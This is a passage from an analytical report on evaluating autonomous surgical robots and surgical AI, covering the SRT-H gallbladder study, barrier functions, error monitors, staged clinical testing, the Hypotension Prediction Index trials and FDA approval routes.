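|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves only as the surgeon directs |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a specific subtask under supervision |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Performs a whole task while the surgeon watches and can intervene |
| 4 | High autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal intervention |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement |

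Of the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023, 86% had level 1 autonomy, including the widely used da Vinci, and 6% had level 3. In September 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. The humanoid robots in ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) were not autonomous. Surgeons steered them remotely and had to recalibrate them several times during the operations, according to UC San Diego.

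Experts sometimes disagree on a robot's level of autonomy. *Surgery 4.0* places robots that mill bone for joint implants and lasers that reshape the eye at level 4. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* places dental robots that drill into the jaw at level 2. Both the joint and dental robots remove bone according to a plan made beforehand, while a clinician supervises.

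*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report on medical equipment that avoids this problem by specifying whether a person or the machine generates the options, selects one, executes it and monitors the result. Both bone robots execute a plan that a person has approved. That description is more informative than a level number, because a clinician can check such a plan before the robot touches the patient. A robot with a learned controller works out its movements during the operation, so nobody can check them all in advance.

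### SRT-H and the eight pig gallbladders

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) followed rules that engineers had written and tracked near-infrared markers on the tissue. By 2022 it had stitched bowel in live animals. The system in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead learned from examples, used ordinary colour video and ran on a research version of the da Vinci.

SRT-H performs one part of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the cystic duct and the artery beside it. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body, about 20 hours in all. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, steered the robot. The dataset divides the task into 17 steps. The robot first grasps the gallbladder. Then, for each of the two tubes, it places three clips and makes one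 cut, returning to a starting position after each clip or cut.

The assistants also recorded recovery demonstrations, deliberately putting an instrument in the wrong place and then correcting its position. To reuse each specimen many times, they fitted clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors just short of closing, except in the last repetition.

The controller in *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* has two layers. Every three seconds, the upper layer takes the five most recent camera images and outputs the next step, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct something, and a correction in words, such as "move the right arm to the right". The lower layer receives the correction if the flag is on and the step otherwise. It combines this instruction with images from the main camera and two cameras on the instruments to generate about two seconds of movement.

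SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight test gallbladders without anyone correcting it. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. People still loaded the clips and changed the instruments. The robot moved more smoothly than the one surgeon it was compared with but took about 41% longer. Axel Krieger, a senior member of the team, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran the robot slowly so that they could intervene.

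Eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, by the earlier formula for runs without a failure. Counting the 136 individual steps instead gives an upper limit of 2.2% per step, which over 17 steps again comes to 31%.

The test also left out the decision that causes most bile duct injuries. Before the robot began clipping and cutting, people dissected the tissue until the critical view of safety was clear. They also excluded about 10% of specimens from the training data because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. The robot's instructions referred to a "left tube" and a "right tube", so it could follow them without working out which was the cystic duct. The result is strong evidence that a learned controller can handle instruments through a long sequence, but it provides very little evidence about whether the controller would recognise a main bile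 duct in the wrong place.

Later simulations suggest that cutting errors are possible even under these favourable conditions. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested SRT-H controllers in a simulator that generates video of what the robot would see, using three of the steps and nine pig specimens. In some failures, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube.

### Results in live animals

Krieger said in July 2025 that the next step was to operate on live pigs. The most informative live-animal result from 2026 comes from another team, which worked on removing the appendix in rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and trained a controller on 849 demonstrations recorded on four live rabbits. Two robot arms then attempted the operation on four other rabbits, cutting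 with an electrically heated instrument.

The robot completed three of the four operations, in each working for 15 to 34 seconds without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the learned controller could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. One failure in four attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 75%. If the fourth operation is excluded because the controller never acted, the true rate could still be as high as 63%.

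The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the controller which phase it was in. The team had trained software to identify the phase from video, but the software agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time on the camera used for the live operations. This drop is much larger than most of those described earlier for new hospitals, and it matters more in a robot. In the team's simulator, replacing the correct phase with the software's estimate cut the share of successful approaches from 81% to 25%.

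Yee and colleagues also found that the common practice of choosing the model that best reproduces a surgeon's recorded movements can favour a more dangerous one. They compared versions of the controller by their error on recordings and by how often each pushed an instrument dangerously far out of line in simulation. As they let training change more of the model, the error on recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs with a dangerous movement rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but the difference is too large to be chance. Tests on recordings don't capture how a robot's small mistakes change what its camera sees next.

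No team seems to have published results from patients for a robot that cuts soft tissue under a learned controller.

### How step errors compound

If each step succeeds with probability s and the steps are independent, an operation with n steps succeeds with probability sⁿ. For 17 steps with 99% success each,

0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84

so about one operation in six would fail. To succeed in 99% of operations, the robot could fail at a given step only about once in 1,700 attempts. In practice failures tend to cluster, because a poor grasp at the start makes every later step harder. Clustering would make the overall success rate somewhat higher than the formula predicts.

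A robot that often makes errors can still be reliable if it recovers from nearly all of them. If it makes an error in a share p of steps and recovers from a share r of those errors, it fails at a step with probability p(1 − r). A robot that errs in 10% of steps but recovers 99% of the time fails at only 0.1% of them. It completes 17 steps 98.3% of the time, compared with 17% without recovery. Recovery is probably why SRT-H did so well despite needing about six corrections per procedure. Videos on the team's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the upper layer redirects it to one.

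The team describes recovery as a way to handle "small, non-critical mistakes". After a wrong cut, r is zero. Suppose the robot above also has a 0.5% chance of cutting the wrong structure at each of its two cuts. Its overall success rate is then 97.3%. Perfect recovery from every other error would raise this only to 99.0%, because one patient in 100 would still have a wrongly cut duct or artery.

SRT-H's upper layer checks for errors every three seconds, but scissors can cut a duct in less time than that, so the check has to come before the scissors close. The robot could simply stop with the blades open around the tube until the surgeon confirms the anatomy. It would have to do this only twice per operation, so the delay would be small.

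### Forbidden regions and limits on speed, force and energy

A forbidden region is a volume of space that the software does not allow an instrument to enter. Some dental robots apply a similar limit, with the surgeon holding the drill while the robot arm keeps it on the planned path. Such limits work best in bone because it keeps its shape, so a region drawn on a scan stays in the right place after registration, apart from any registration error.

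Soft tissue moves when the patient breathes and when the surgeon pulls on it. A protected region around the main bile duct would have to follow the duct from one camera image to the next, so the safeguard would depend on the same kind of video model the robot uses.

Limits on the instruments themselves do not require a model of the anatomy. The rabbit robot could not move its instruments faster than 50 mm per second, although the surgeon had sometimes moved them at 110. The software was also set to abort if an instrument drifted more than 5 mm from the point where it passed through the abdominal wall, because such drift can tear the wall. The drift never exceeded 0.84 mm under the learned controller, and all the larger deviations that day happened while a person was steering the arms.

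The robot could cut with heat only if the controller's request was strong enough and occurred twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed, and the operator had released a separate lock. The jaws were closed in all 108 measurements taken while the controller was applying heat.

These protections work well against a robot that moves wildly or burns tissue by brushing against it, but none of them would stop a controlled, accurate cut through the wrong duct. A force limit would not help much either, because sharp scissors need little force.

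### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows an instrument down as it approaches protected tissue. Let d be the distance from the instrument's tip to the tissue, m a safety margin, and

h = d − m

The tip is outside the margin as long as h is positive. The software allows only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant chosen by the designer. If the tissue is still, this means that the tip may approach at a speed of at most α(d − m). With α equal to 1 per second and a margin of 8 mm, the limit is 20 mm per second at a distance of 28 mm, 5 mm per second at 13 mm, and zero at 8 mm.

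If h starts at h₀ and the condition always holds, then after t seconds h is at least h₀e^(−αt). This bound shrinks but never reaches zero, so the tip never crosses the margin. The software checks each movement the learned controller proposes and replaces any that breaks the condition with the closest movement that satisfies it, so the robot can still move sideways or away. Designers can add this filter to any learned controller without understanding how the controller works.

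The proof assumes that the software knows the true distance and that the robot responds at once. In reality, the software has only an estimate from a camera image that is already slightly old. The margin must therefore cover both problems:

m ≥ ε + vτ

Here ε is the largest error in the perceived distance, v is the speed at which the tip and the tissue approach each other, and τ is the total delay between the image and the robot's response. At 20 mm per second, the tip and the tissue move 5 mm closer during a delay of 250 milliseconds. The table also includes a perception error of 3 mm.

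| Speed | Travel in 250 ms | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/s | 1.25 mm | 4.25 mm |
| 20 mm/s | 5 mm | 8 mm |
| 50 mm/s | 12.5 mm | 15.5 mm |

If the robot has to cut 6 mm away from the main bile duct, a margin of 8 mm makes the operation impossible. The robot could make the cut at 5 mm per second, but slowing down further would gain little because the perception error stays the same at any speed.

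Delays in real systems can exceed 250 milliseconds. Yee and colleagues measured a pure delay of 85 milliseconds in their robot arms, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. At the top speed of 50 mm per second, a tip with this response would travel about 14.5 mm after a command to stop, unless a separate brake acted faster. Camera and computer delays would add about 4 mm.

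The barrier's mathematical guarantee applies only to the estimated distance from a structure, so no reasonable margin covers a structure that the model does not detect. The pituitary model described at the start missed most of the carotid arteries in its test data, so a barrier built on its output would have left them largely unprotected. If a model mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, the barrier will keep the scissors away from the wrong duct.

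### What run-time monitors detect

A run-time monitor is a separate program that tracks the operation and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. In *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh (2026) trained one to detect technical errors in suturing, such as a needle slipping in the tissue or an instrument leaving the camera's view. Surgeons were steering the robots, so these are human errors, but a monitor for an autonomous robot would also have to detect technical errors.

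On practice tasks outside the body, the monitor's F1 score was 0.760. The paper does not give a separate detection rate, but if the monitor missed errors as often as it raised false alarms, it would have caught about 76% of the two-second stretches that contained an error. It was tested on new attempts by surgeons who were also in the training data, so the score may overstate how well it would work for a new surgeon.

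The F1 score on video from real operations was almost as high, at 0.746, but accuracy was only 62.3%. These figures imply that the monitor correctly flagged about 55% of all stretches as errors and correctly passed only about 7%. The 55% is puzzling because the paper states that only about 40% of stretches in this collection contain errors. The eight test videos may have had a higher share of errors than the rest. If that share was 60%, a monitor that flagged every stretch would have had an F1 score of 0.75. The score for real surgery is therefore weak evidence that the monitor can tell good work from bad.

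Roodabeh and colleagues report a computing time of about 36 milliseconds, the shortest among the methods they compared. The delay in detecting an error is longer because the monitor examines a new two-second stretch of data only every 1.2 seconds. An error that begins just after one stretch ends goes unexamined for up to 1.2 seconds, in which an instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels 24 mm. Since the computer is idle most of that time, the monitor could examine a new stretch several times a second. It might still need more data from the error before sounding an alarm. In the paper's illustrated example, the monitor's estimate rose as soon as the first error appeared but never became high enough to trigger an alarm.

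SRT-H's correction flag also works as a kind of monitor, and was right 95% of the time. It could still have missed many errors. If the robot needed a correction in 10% of checks, a flag that was always off would be right 90% of the time while missing every error.

Useful monitors for autonomous surgery will probably need to look for fewer, more serious events, because a robot that stopped for every technical error would rarely finish an operation. In the real operations, about 30% of video frames contained technical errors, and most of these errors did no lasting harm.

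### When stopping is dangerous

The safe response to an alarm depends on what a surgical robot is doing, whereas many other machines can simply stop. A robot that is moving towards tissue can usually stop without harm. A robot whose heated instrument is touching tissue must switch off the heat first, because stopping in place would deepen the burn. If a robot is gripping an organ, holding still may tear the tissue when the patient breathes, but letting go may open a vessel that the grip was keeping closed.

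Bleeding is the hardest case. If a vessel loses 300 ml of blood a minute, a ten-second pause means losing 50 ml, which an adult can easily tolerate. But the blood may also cover the vessel, so the surgeon takes over with a worse view than the robot had when the alarm sounded. It may be safer for the robot to keep pressing on the vessel while it calls for help. Designers need to define a safe response for each step and test that the robot can carry it out when its camera is covered in blood. Experiments on organs outside the body cannot test this. SRT-H still performed well when Kim's team used red dye to imitate the look of blood, but the dye does not keep flowing as blood would from an open vessel.

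Handover means transferring control between the robot and the surgeon. A surgeon who takes over in an emergency must already be at the controls, know which step the robot was performing and why it stopped, and have the right instrument loaded. The controls must also match the instruments' current positions, or the instruments may jerk when the surgeon first moves them. Most importantly, the surgeon must have been paying attention, which becomes harder the longer the robot works without a mistake.

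Handover can also fail when the surgeon passes control to the robot. In the fourth rabbit, the joint limit stopped the robot because the surgeon had handed over control while its left arm was in a position from which it could not move well. Before each handover, the team compared six measurements of the instruments' positions with the range in the training demonstrations. In two of the three successful operations, the team went ahead with only four of the six within range. A check does not protect against an unfamiliar starting position if people can override it.

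*The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons work with robots, proposes that every automated function should come with a statement of the conditions it was designed for, its uncertainty, its likely failures, its handover plan, and who may override it. This is sensible, but the handover plan must also give the surgeon enough time to take over. If a monitor takes 1.2 seconds to raise an alarm and the surgeon needs another five to understand the situation, the robot must be able to keep the patient safe by itself for more than six seconds.

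Tests should also report stops separately from other failures, because a robot could avoid every injury by stopping in every operation. *EndoRSI* (2026) tested a robot that steers an endoscope through pig windpipes and classed each attempt as a success, an ordinary failure or an emergency stop. The team made 231 attempts, some with a person steering, but treated only the six windpipes as independent specimens. A study would need many more animals to show how often such a robot stops when it should.

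## Which tests should come before routine clinical use

Tests on animals can show whether a robot stops in time, but not whether surgeons will trust it too much. Every kind of test misses some failures, so developers need several, with the safer ones done before a method is used on patients. Cosma and colleagues propose such an order for video methods in gallbladder removal, with a safety check before each new stage. They argue that the evidence should be stronger the closer an output comes to an irreversible action, but they do not set pass marks, so developers have to choose these for each method in advance.

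### Recordings from unseen hospitals

Developers can test a model on recorded operations without risk to patients. They freeze the model and its cut-offs, then run it on recordings of consecutive operations from hospitals that supplied no training data. This can reveal a drop in performance that does not appear in tests on data similar to the training data. In one study that Cosma and colleagues reviewed, a model had an overlap score of 0.96 out of 1 on frames from the collection it was trained on, but missed much of the anatomy in another set of images.

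The recordings must include enough cases in which the right answer is "no". One detector of the main bile duct was right in 94.4% of 499 short clips from fluorescence-guided operations. It found the duct in 465 of the 468 clips that showed it, but also reported a duct in 25 of the 31 that did not.

Tests on recordings of real injuries are especially informative. Researchers ran the go/no-go model on recordings of 11 operations with a bile duct injury and 11 without. Instruments touched tissue outside the Go zone more often in the operations with an injury. But some of the contacts that caused the injuries were inside the Go zone, so a surgeon who followed the display might still have caused those injuries.

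Recordings cannot show how a display changes what surgeons do. Developers should go back to training the model if, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, dangerous errors could exceed their limit in the hospital or patient group where it performs worst. They should also stop if a much simpler rule works as well as the model.

### Bench tests and simulation

In bench tests, engineers connect the complete system to cameras and screens and try to make it fail, for example by unplugging a cable, freezing the image or restarting the computer halfway through. They also measure delay, because if tissue moves at 20 mm per second, an outline that lags by 200 milliseconds is 4 mm out of place, which is most of the width of a normal main bile duct.

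If an outdated outline ever stays on the screen without a warning, testing should stop until engineers have found the cause, because the fault could recur during an operation. Simulation lets testers add rare combinations of events and show surgeons deliberate errors. Neither these tests nor simulation can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for.

### Tissue, animals and cadavers

Tests on tissue outside the body show whether a robot can grip, clip and cut real material. Live animals add breathing and bleeding, but their anatomy differs from that of patients. Cadavers have human anatomy, including its variants, but do not bleed. A robot that cuts should pass all three kinds of test. Testing in pigs reveals little about software that only adds markings to a video, because recordings of human operations are closer to its intended use.

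Animal experiments are usually small, so they are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. One failure among 20 animals is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 20%. Developers should therefore pause testing after a single failed emergency stop or an injury that a safeguard was supposed to prevent. After fixing the cause, they should start counting again from zero.

### Silent trials

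In a silent trial, the method runs during live operations without showing its output to the surgical team. Researchers can measure delays, breakdowns and disagreements with experts while the patient receives ordinary care. If they include every eligible patient, they see the emergencies and poor images that are often missing from research datasets. A silent trial can also catch simple faults, such as the computer failure in the pituitary trial.

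Cosma and colleagues describe a silent trial of a system called SurgFlow that included only three operations. Silent trials add so little risk that they can include 300 operations or more. If no dangerous errors occur in 300 operations, the upper limit on the rate of such errors falls to 1%.

The main weakness of testing with the output hidden is that surgeons can't react to it. Surgeons who can see an outline may hold the camera differently, which changes the images the model receives. Hiding the output also creates an ethical problem if a researcher watching it sees a credible warning just before the surgeon cuts, so the protocol should specify who may interrupt. The display should stay off if the system breaks down too often or makes more dangerous errors than it did on recordings.

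### First supervised use

A few experienced surgeons then use the method on patients, confirming the anatomy independently before each irreversible step. This stage can reveal whether the display distracts them, covers tissue they need to see or appears too late. It includes too few operations (six for the pituitary system) to show that injuries are rare. News reports of a first operation, such as TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026), provide little evidence beyond the fact that a system can run in an operating room.

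The team should pause testing after any serious injury the method might have contributed to. It should also pause if a surgeon is still following a wrong output after the last check, even if the patient is unharmed. Someone outside the development team should decide whether to resume.

### Comparative trials

A comparative trial measures whether patients do better with the method than without it. Researchers can randomise patients or surgeons. In a stepped-wedge trial, which Cosma and colleagues suggest, hospitals start using the method one after another in random order, so each provides data on operations with and without it. Most trials will also need registries to count rare injuries. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if the method causes harm or a useful benefit becomes very unlikely.

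A test result applies only to the version tested. After a change, developers should restart testing from the earliest test whose result the change could affect. For a retrained model, that is the test on recordings from hospitals not represented in the training data. If the same model is moved to a new computer, bench tests and a short silent trial may be enough.

### Reporting guidelines and pass marks

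Surgeons and research methodologists introduced IDEAL, one of several published frameworks for organising this work, in 2009. It divides the evaluation of a new operation into five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. The idea stage covers the first patients. In development, a few surgeons refine the technique. In exploration, more surgeons use it while researchers prepare a trial and study how quickly the surgeons learn. Assessment usually uses randomised trials, and long-term study usually uses registries. A version for devices, IDEAL-D, adds a preclinical stage for bench and animal work.

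In 2024, an IDEAL group published recommendations for surgical robots. They cover development, comparative studies and long-term monitoring, with particular emphasis on learning curves, human factors, training and cost. A robot can change how the whole team works, so a study of patients alone may miss some of its effects.

The other three frameworks are reporting guidelines. DECIDE-AI (2022) applies to early live studies of AI that supports decisions. Its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones include descriptions of the users, the errors and how people worked with the system. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both from 2020, extend existing guidelines for randomised trials. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items for protocols and CONSORT-AI adds 14 for reports, including the software version, the handling of poor input data and the analysis of errors.

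None of these frameworks specifies how accurate a method must be. A trial of a dangerous product could satisfy every item in CONSORT-AI, although the report would make the danger easier to see. IDEAL also recommends which kind of study to do at each stage, but it does not set an acceptable injury rate. If a manufacturer says its study followed one of these guidelines, a hospital still has to ask what result the study was required to reach and who set that requirement.

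### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Warnings of low blood pressure are much easier to test than warnings of a duct injury, because low pressure is common enough to measure in a trial with a few dozen patients. Yet the best-known product went through several randomised trials before researchers showed that its machine learning might add little.

The Hypotension Prediction Index, developed by Edwards Lifesciences, predicts hypotension from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. Its developers defined hypotension as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the index combines 23 features of the wave into a number from 0 to 100 and warns 5 to 15 minutes ahead. The usual threshold for treatment is 85.

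Hatib and colleagues at Edwards developed the index using records from 1,334 patients and validated it in a separate group of 204 (HealthDay News, 2018). In these early results, the index had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87% fifteen minutes before an episode.

In the 2020 HYPE trial, low blood pressure fell to about a quarter, which seemed to confirm that the index was useful. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* lists the trial as unblinded and funded by Edwards. Another trial, with 214 patients, found no reduction. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, that trial's investigators suggested that anaesthetists had ignored the alerts, or had found the warning time too short or the treatment plan too complex.

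Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argued that the choice of cases had inflated the index's accuracy. The developers took their non-hypotensive examples from periods when blood pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. This left out the moments when a patient's pressure was slightly low and then recovered, which are the hardest to tell apart from the start of a hypotensive episode.

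The way researchers select test cases can greatly change how accurate an alarm appears. Suppose blood pressure is between 65 and 75 mmHg at 300 moments, and hypotension follows 90 of them. An alarm that sounds whenever the pressure is in this range would be right 30% of the time. If researchers leave out the 210 moments after which the pressure recovered, the same alarm would appear to be right every time. Testing at another hospital does not correct this error if the testers select cases in the same way.

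The published accuracy curve gave a hint of the problem, because at one threshold the index had a sensitivity of about 55% and a specificity of 100%. Every patient who reached that threshold would therefore have gone on to develop hypotension. Wijeysundera (2022), in the editorial *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, considered such accuracy unlikely because bleeding and the surgeon's actions can change blood pressure suddenly.

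Later studies compared the index with the blood pressure already on the monitor. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which the two had a rank correlation of 0.99, so knowing the current pressure was almost enough to know the index. *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, also based on 100 patients, concludes that a simple pressure threshold predicts hypotension as well as the index's alarm does. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024), in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, argue that the selection of cases may have led the algorithm to learn almost entirely from the current pressure.

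The manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, states in *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software* that the index predicts better than mean arterial pressure and six other measurements, citing a retrospective analysis from two centres. That analysis is weak support, because Enevoldsen and Vistisen found similar problems in other validation studies, and the comparison in *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective* was prospective.

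The trials that found less hypotension compared ordinary care with a package of an early alarm and a treatment plan. The package may well work despite the criticism, but a plain alarm set a little above 65 mmHg might have done the same. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* describes a better design, in which one group was treated by a plan that used the index, one by a plan that did not, and one received standard care. The median time with hypotension was 7 minutes with the index and 46 with standard care. With 25 patients per group, however, the trial could detect only large differences between the two plans.

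Treating low blood pressure earlier can lead to overtreatment. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* reports a trial of 99 patients in which using the index reduced hypotension from a median of 0.50 mmHg to 0.16 mmHg, averaged over the operation. But patients treated using the index also had more hypertension and received more of a drug that raises blood pressure.

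The largest trial, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), measured harm to patients. It randomised patients at 28 hospitals and analysed 917. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients whose treatment was guided by the index and 7.0% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Complications of any kind occurred in 31.9% of the index group and 29.7% of the others.

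The result does not rule out a benefit, because the confidence interval runs from 46% fewer kidney injuries to 49% more. A trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the true rate of kidney injury fell from 7% to about 3%. The researchers also did not record blood pressure during surgery or whether doctors followed the treatment plan, so it is unclear whether the index failed or the doctors did not use it as intended.

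*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients and found a similar result. Using the index shortened hypotension by about 20 minutes but did not significantly reduce kidney injury, complications or deaths. About 70% of the patients in the kidney analysis came from the 917-patient trial, so the pooled result is only partly independent of that trial.

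*Year in Review 2025* summarises a lung surgery trial that also found less hypotension but no fewer kidney injuries (five of 75 patients with the index and three of 71 without). Part of the problem may be the target itself. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) describes a trial that used a different prediction model to set higher blood pressure targets for patients at higher risk. The investigators planned to enrol 5,000 patients but stopped early for futility, and disability six months after surgery was almost the same in both groups.

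Patients may still benefit in other ways. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* reports a trial of 100 women having planned caesarean sections, in which those treated with the index had less hypotension, nausea and vomiting. The control group had standard cuff monitoring, so the continuous readings that come with the index may explain part of the improvement.

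A silent trial could have exposed the selection problem early and cheaply, because it would have recorded every moment of each operation, including dips in blood pressure from which patients recovered. Developers should have used those same recordings to compare the index with the current pressure. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, chose three useful measures for this comparison: how early the alarm comes, how often it is right and how many episodes it misses.

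### Trials of video guidance

Video guidance is at an earlier stage. Of the 39 reports that Cosma and colleagues assessed, 24 covered only offline work or tests on the developers' own data, eight used later or outside data, six tested a method prospectively in the operating room, and one followed a product in routine use. The table lists the main studies with surgeons or live operations.

| Method | Participants | Endpoint | Result |
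|---|---|---|---|
| Live check of the critical view | 40 planned operations | Agreement with the operating surgeon | 33 of 34 adequate views and 6 of 6 inadequate ones |
| Another live check of the critical view | 40 planned operations | Agreement with three blinded surgeons | Full agreement, and every view was adequate |
| Alert-zone display on recordings | 10 surgeons, randomised | Choice of a safe place to cut | 58% correct without it, 90% with it |
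| Coaching with AI feedback | 18 surgeons, randomised | Critical view achieved | From 11% to 78% |
| Video scoring in routine use | 18 surgeons at three hospitals | Quality of the critical view | Better for 15 surgeons |

The two live checks are less reassuring than their results suggest. The most dangerous error is to confirm an inadequate view, but one study had no inadequate views and the other had only six, so the true rate of false confirmations could be as high as 39%. That second study also used the operating surgeon's judgement as the right answer, although a surgeon who has misread the anatomy would be wrong in the cases that matter. *The digital scalpel* points out that nearly all such evidence comes from planned operations with little inflammation, where a good surgeon least needs help.

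The alert-zone result is promising because the 2026 pilot by Sonoda and colleagues measured surgeons' decisions instead of overlap with an expert's outline. But the surgeons answered questions about videos, and only about five had the display. In another experiment with recordings, anatomical outlines changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and experts judged 70% of those changes to be safer. The remaining changes, about 8% of all answers, were not judged safer, and some may have been worse.

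The coaching study has the largest effect, and *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports that the difference between coached surgeons and those who taught themselves was statistically significant. Surgeons received the feedback between operations, so a wrong output could not lead directly to a cut. This makes coaching a safer first use than live guidance, though the study excluded the more severely inflamed gallbladders.

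A randomised trial in Toronto tests live guidance. Veeva's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* describes a plan for 10 surgeons or trainees and 50 patients at two hospitals. Surgeons in the AI group each perform five operations with the go/no-go display and a second model that assesses the critical view of safety. According to Syfrah, they can have the display turned off at any time. This protects patients but may weaken any effect. The primary endpoint is the critical view of safety, according to Clinical Trials Finder.

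BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives the trial's start date as September 2025, its completion date as July 2026 and its enrolment as 70, which may include surgeons as well as patients. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. With 25 operations per group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share of operations with adequate views from 15% to about 50%. That chance is lower for smaller increases, or if results vary between surgeons. At an injury rate of 0.4%, researchers would expect 0.2 bile duct injuries in 50 operations.

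None of these studies used bile duct injury as its main endpoint or was large enough to show a change in the injury rate. The Toronto trial could show that guidance changes what surgeons do, which would justify a larger trial but not routine use to prevent injuries.

### Evidence for different uses

The table matches the tests to three kinds of use. "Diagnostic software" here means software whose results a doctor has time to check. Blood pressure warnings count as advice during surgery but need less evidence than most such advice, because their errors are easier to correct.

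| Test | Diagnostic software | Advice during surgery | Autonomous action on tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings from unseen hospitals | Essential, with results for the worst group | Essential, with emphasis on difficult cases just before an irreversible step | Essential for recognising anatomy, but cannot test movement |
| Bench and simulation | Check that the right result reaches the right patient's record | Test delays, frozen images and restarts, and plant errors in front of surgeons | Also test sensor faults, emergency stops and handover to the surgeon |
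| Tissue, animals and cadavers | Rarely useful | Useful for navigation, less so for video displays | Essential, including live animals that bleed |
| Silent trial | Short trial to check data and workload | Hundreds of consecutive operations, including emergencies | The robot proposes movements while the surgeon operates, which cannot show how its own errors would build up |
| First supervised use | Doctors see the result beside the usual tests | Experienced surgeons confirm the anatomy before each cut | One step at a time, with a surgeon at the controls and approval before each cut |
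| Comparative trial | Accuracy against usual diagnosis, and patient outcomes if treatment changes | Randomised comparison with usual surgery and with a simple alternative | Randomised comparison with surgeons doing the same step, with a registry to count injuries |

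## What regulators require before and after approval

No regulator requires a company to complete this whole series of tests. In the United States, the evidence a company needs depends mainly on whether the FDA classifies its device as low risk (class I), moderate risk (class II) or high risk (class III).

### The three US routes

Most class II devices reach the market through the 510(k) route. The company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the difference raises no new kind of safety question and tests show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Bench measurements and recordings are often enough to show this, and most 510(k) submissions contain no clinical trial.

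De Novo is the route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate. The FDA weighs the device's benefits and risks directly, then writes special controls that later devices of the same type must also meet. The Hypotension Prediction Index reached the market this way in 2018, as did Virtual Incision's miniature surgeon-controlled robot for removing part of the bowel in 2024. The robot's special controls include clinical testing before and after marketing and a training programme for users, according to Innolitics' *DEN230025*. The FDA can therefore require clinical evidence without placing a device in class III.

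Class III devices need premarket approval. The company must give the FDA scientific evidence that provides reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use, which nearly always requires clinical studies.

FDA's *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) states that surgical robots are in class II, so a new one can use the 510(k) route if it has a predicate. That classification dates from a time when robots copied the surgeon's hand movements. A robot that determines on its own where to cut raises a new kind of safety question, so it would probably need De Novo or premarket approval.

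By mid-2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries. About three-quarters had gone through the radiology panel, one of the specialist groups that review devices, and only about 1% through the panel for general and plastic surgery. The 1% understates how much AI surgical teams use, because sinus navigation goes through the ear, nose and throat panel and blood pressure warnings through the cardiovascular one. But it suggests that reviewers have few precedents for software that guides surgeons as they cut.

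### How equivalence allows gradual change

The predicate in a 510(k) may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, and small losses in performance can add up along such a chain. Suppose a video model finds 95% of dangerous tissue and four successors each find 1.5 percentage points less than the one before. Reviewers might accept every step as equivalent, but the last model would find only 89% and miss more than twice as much dangerous tissue as the first.

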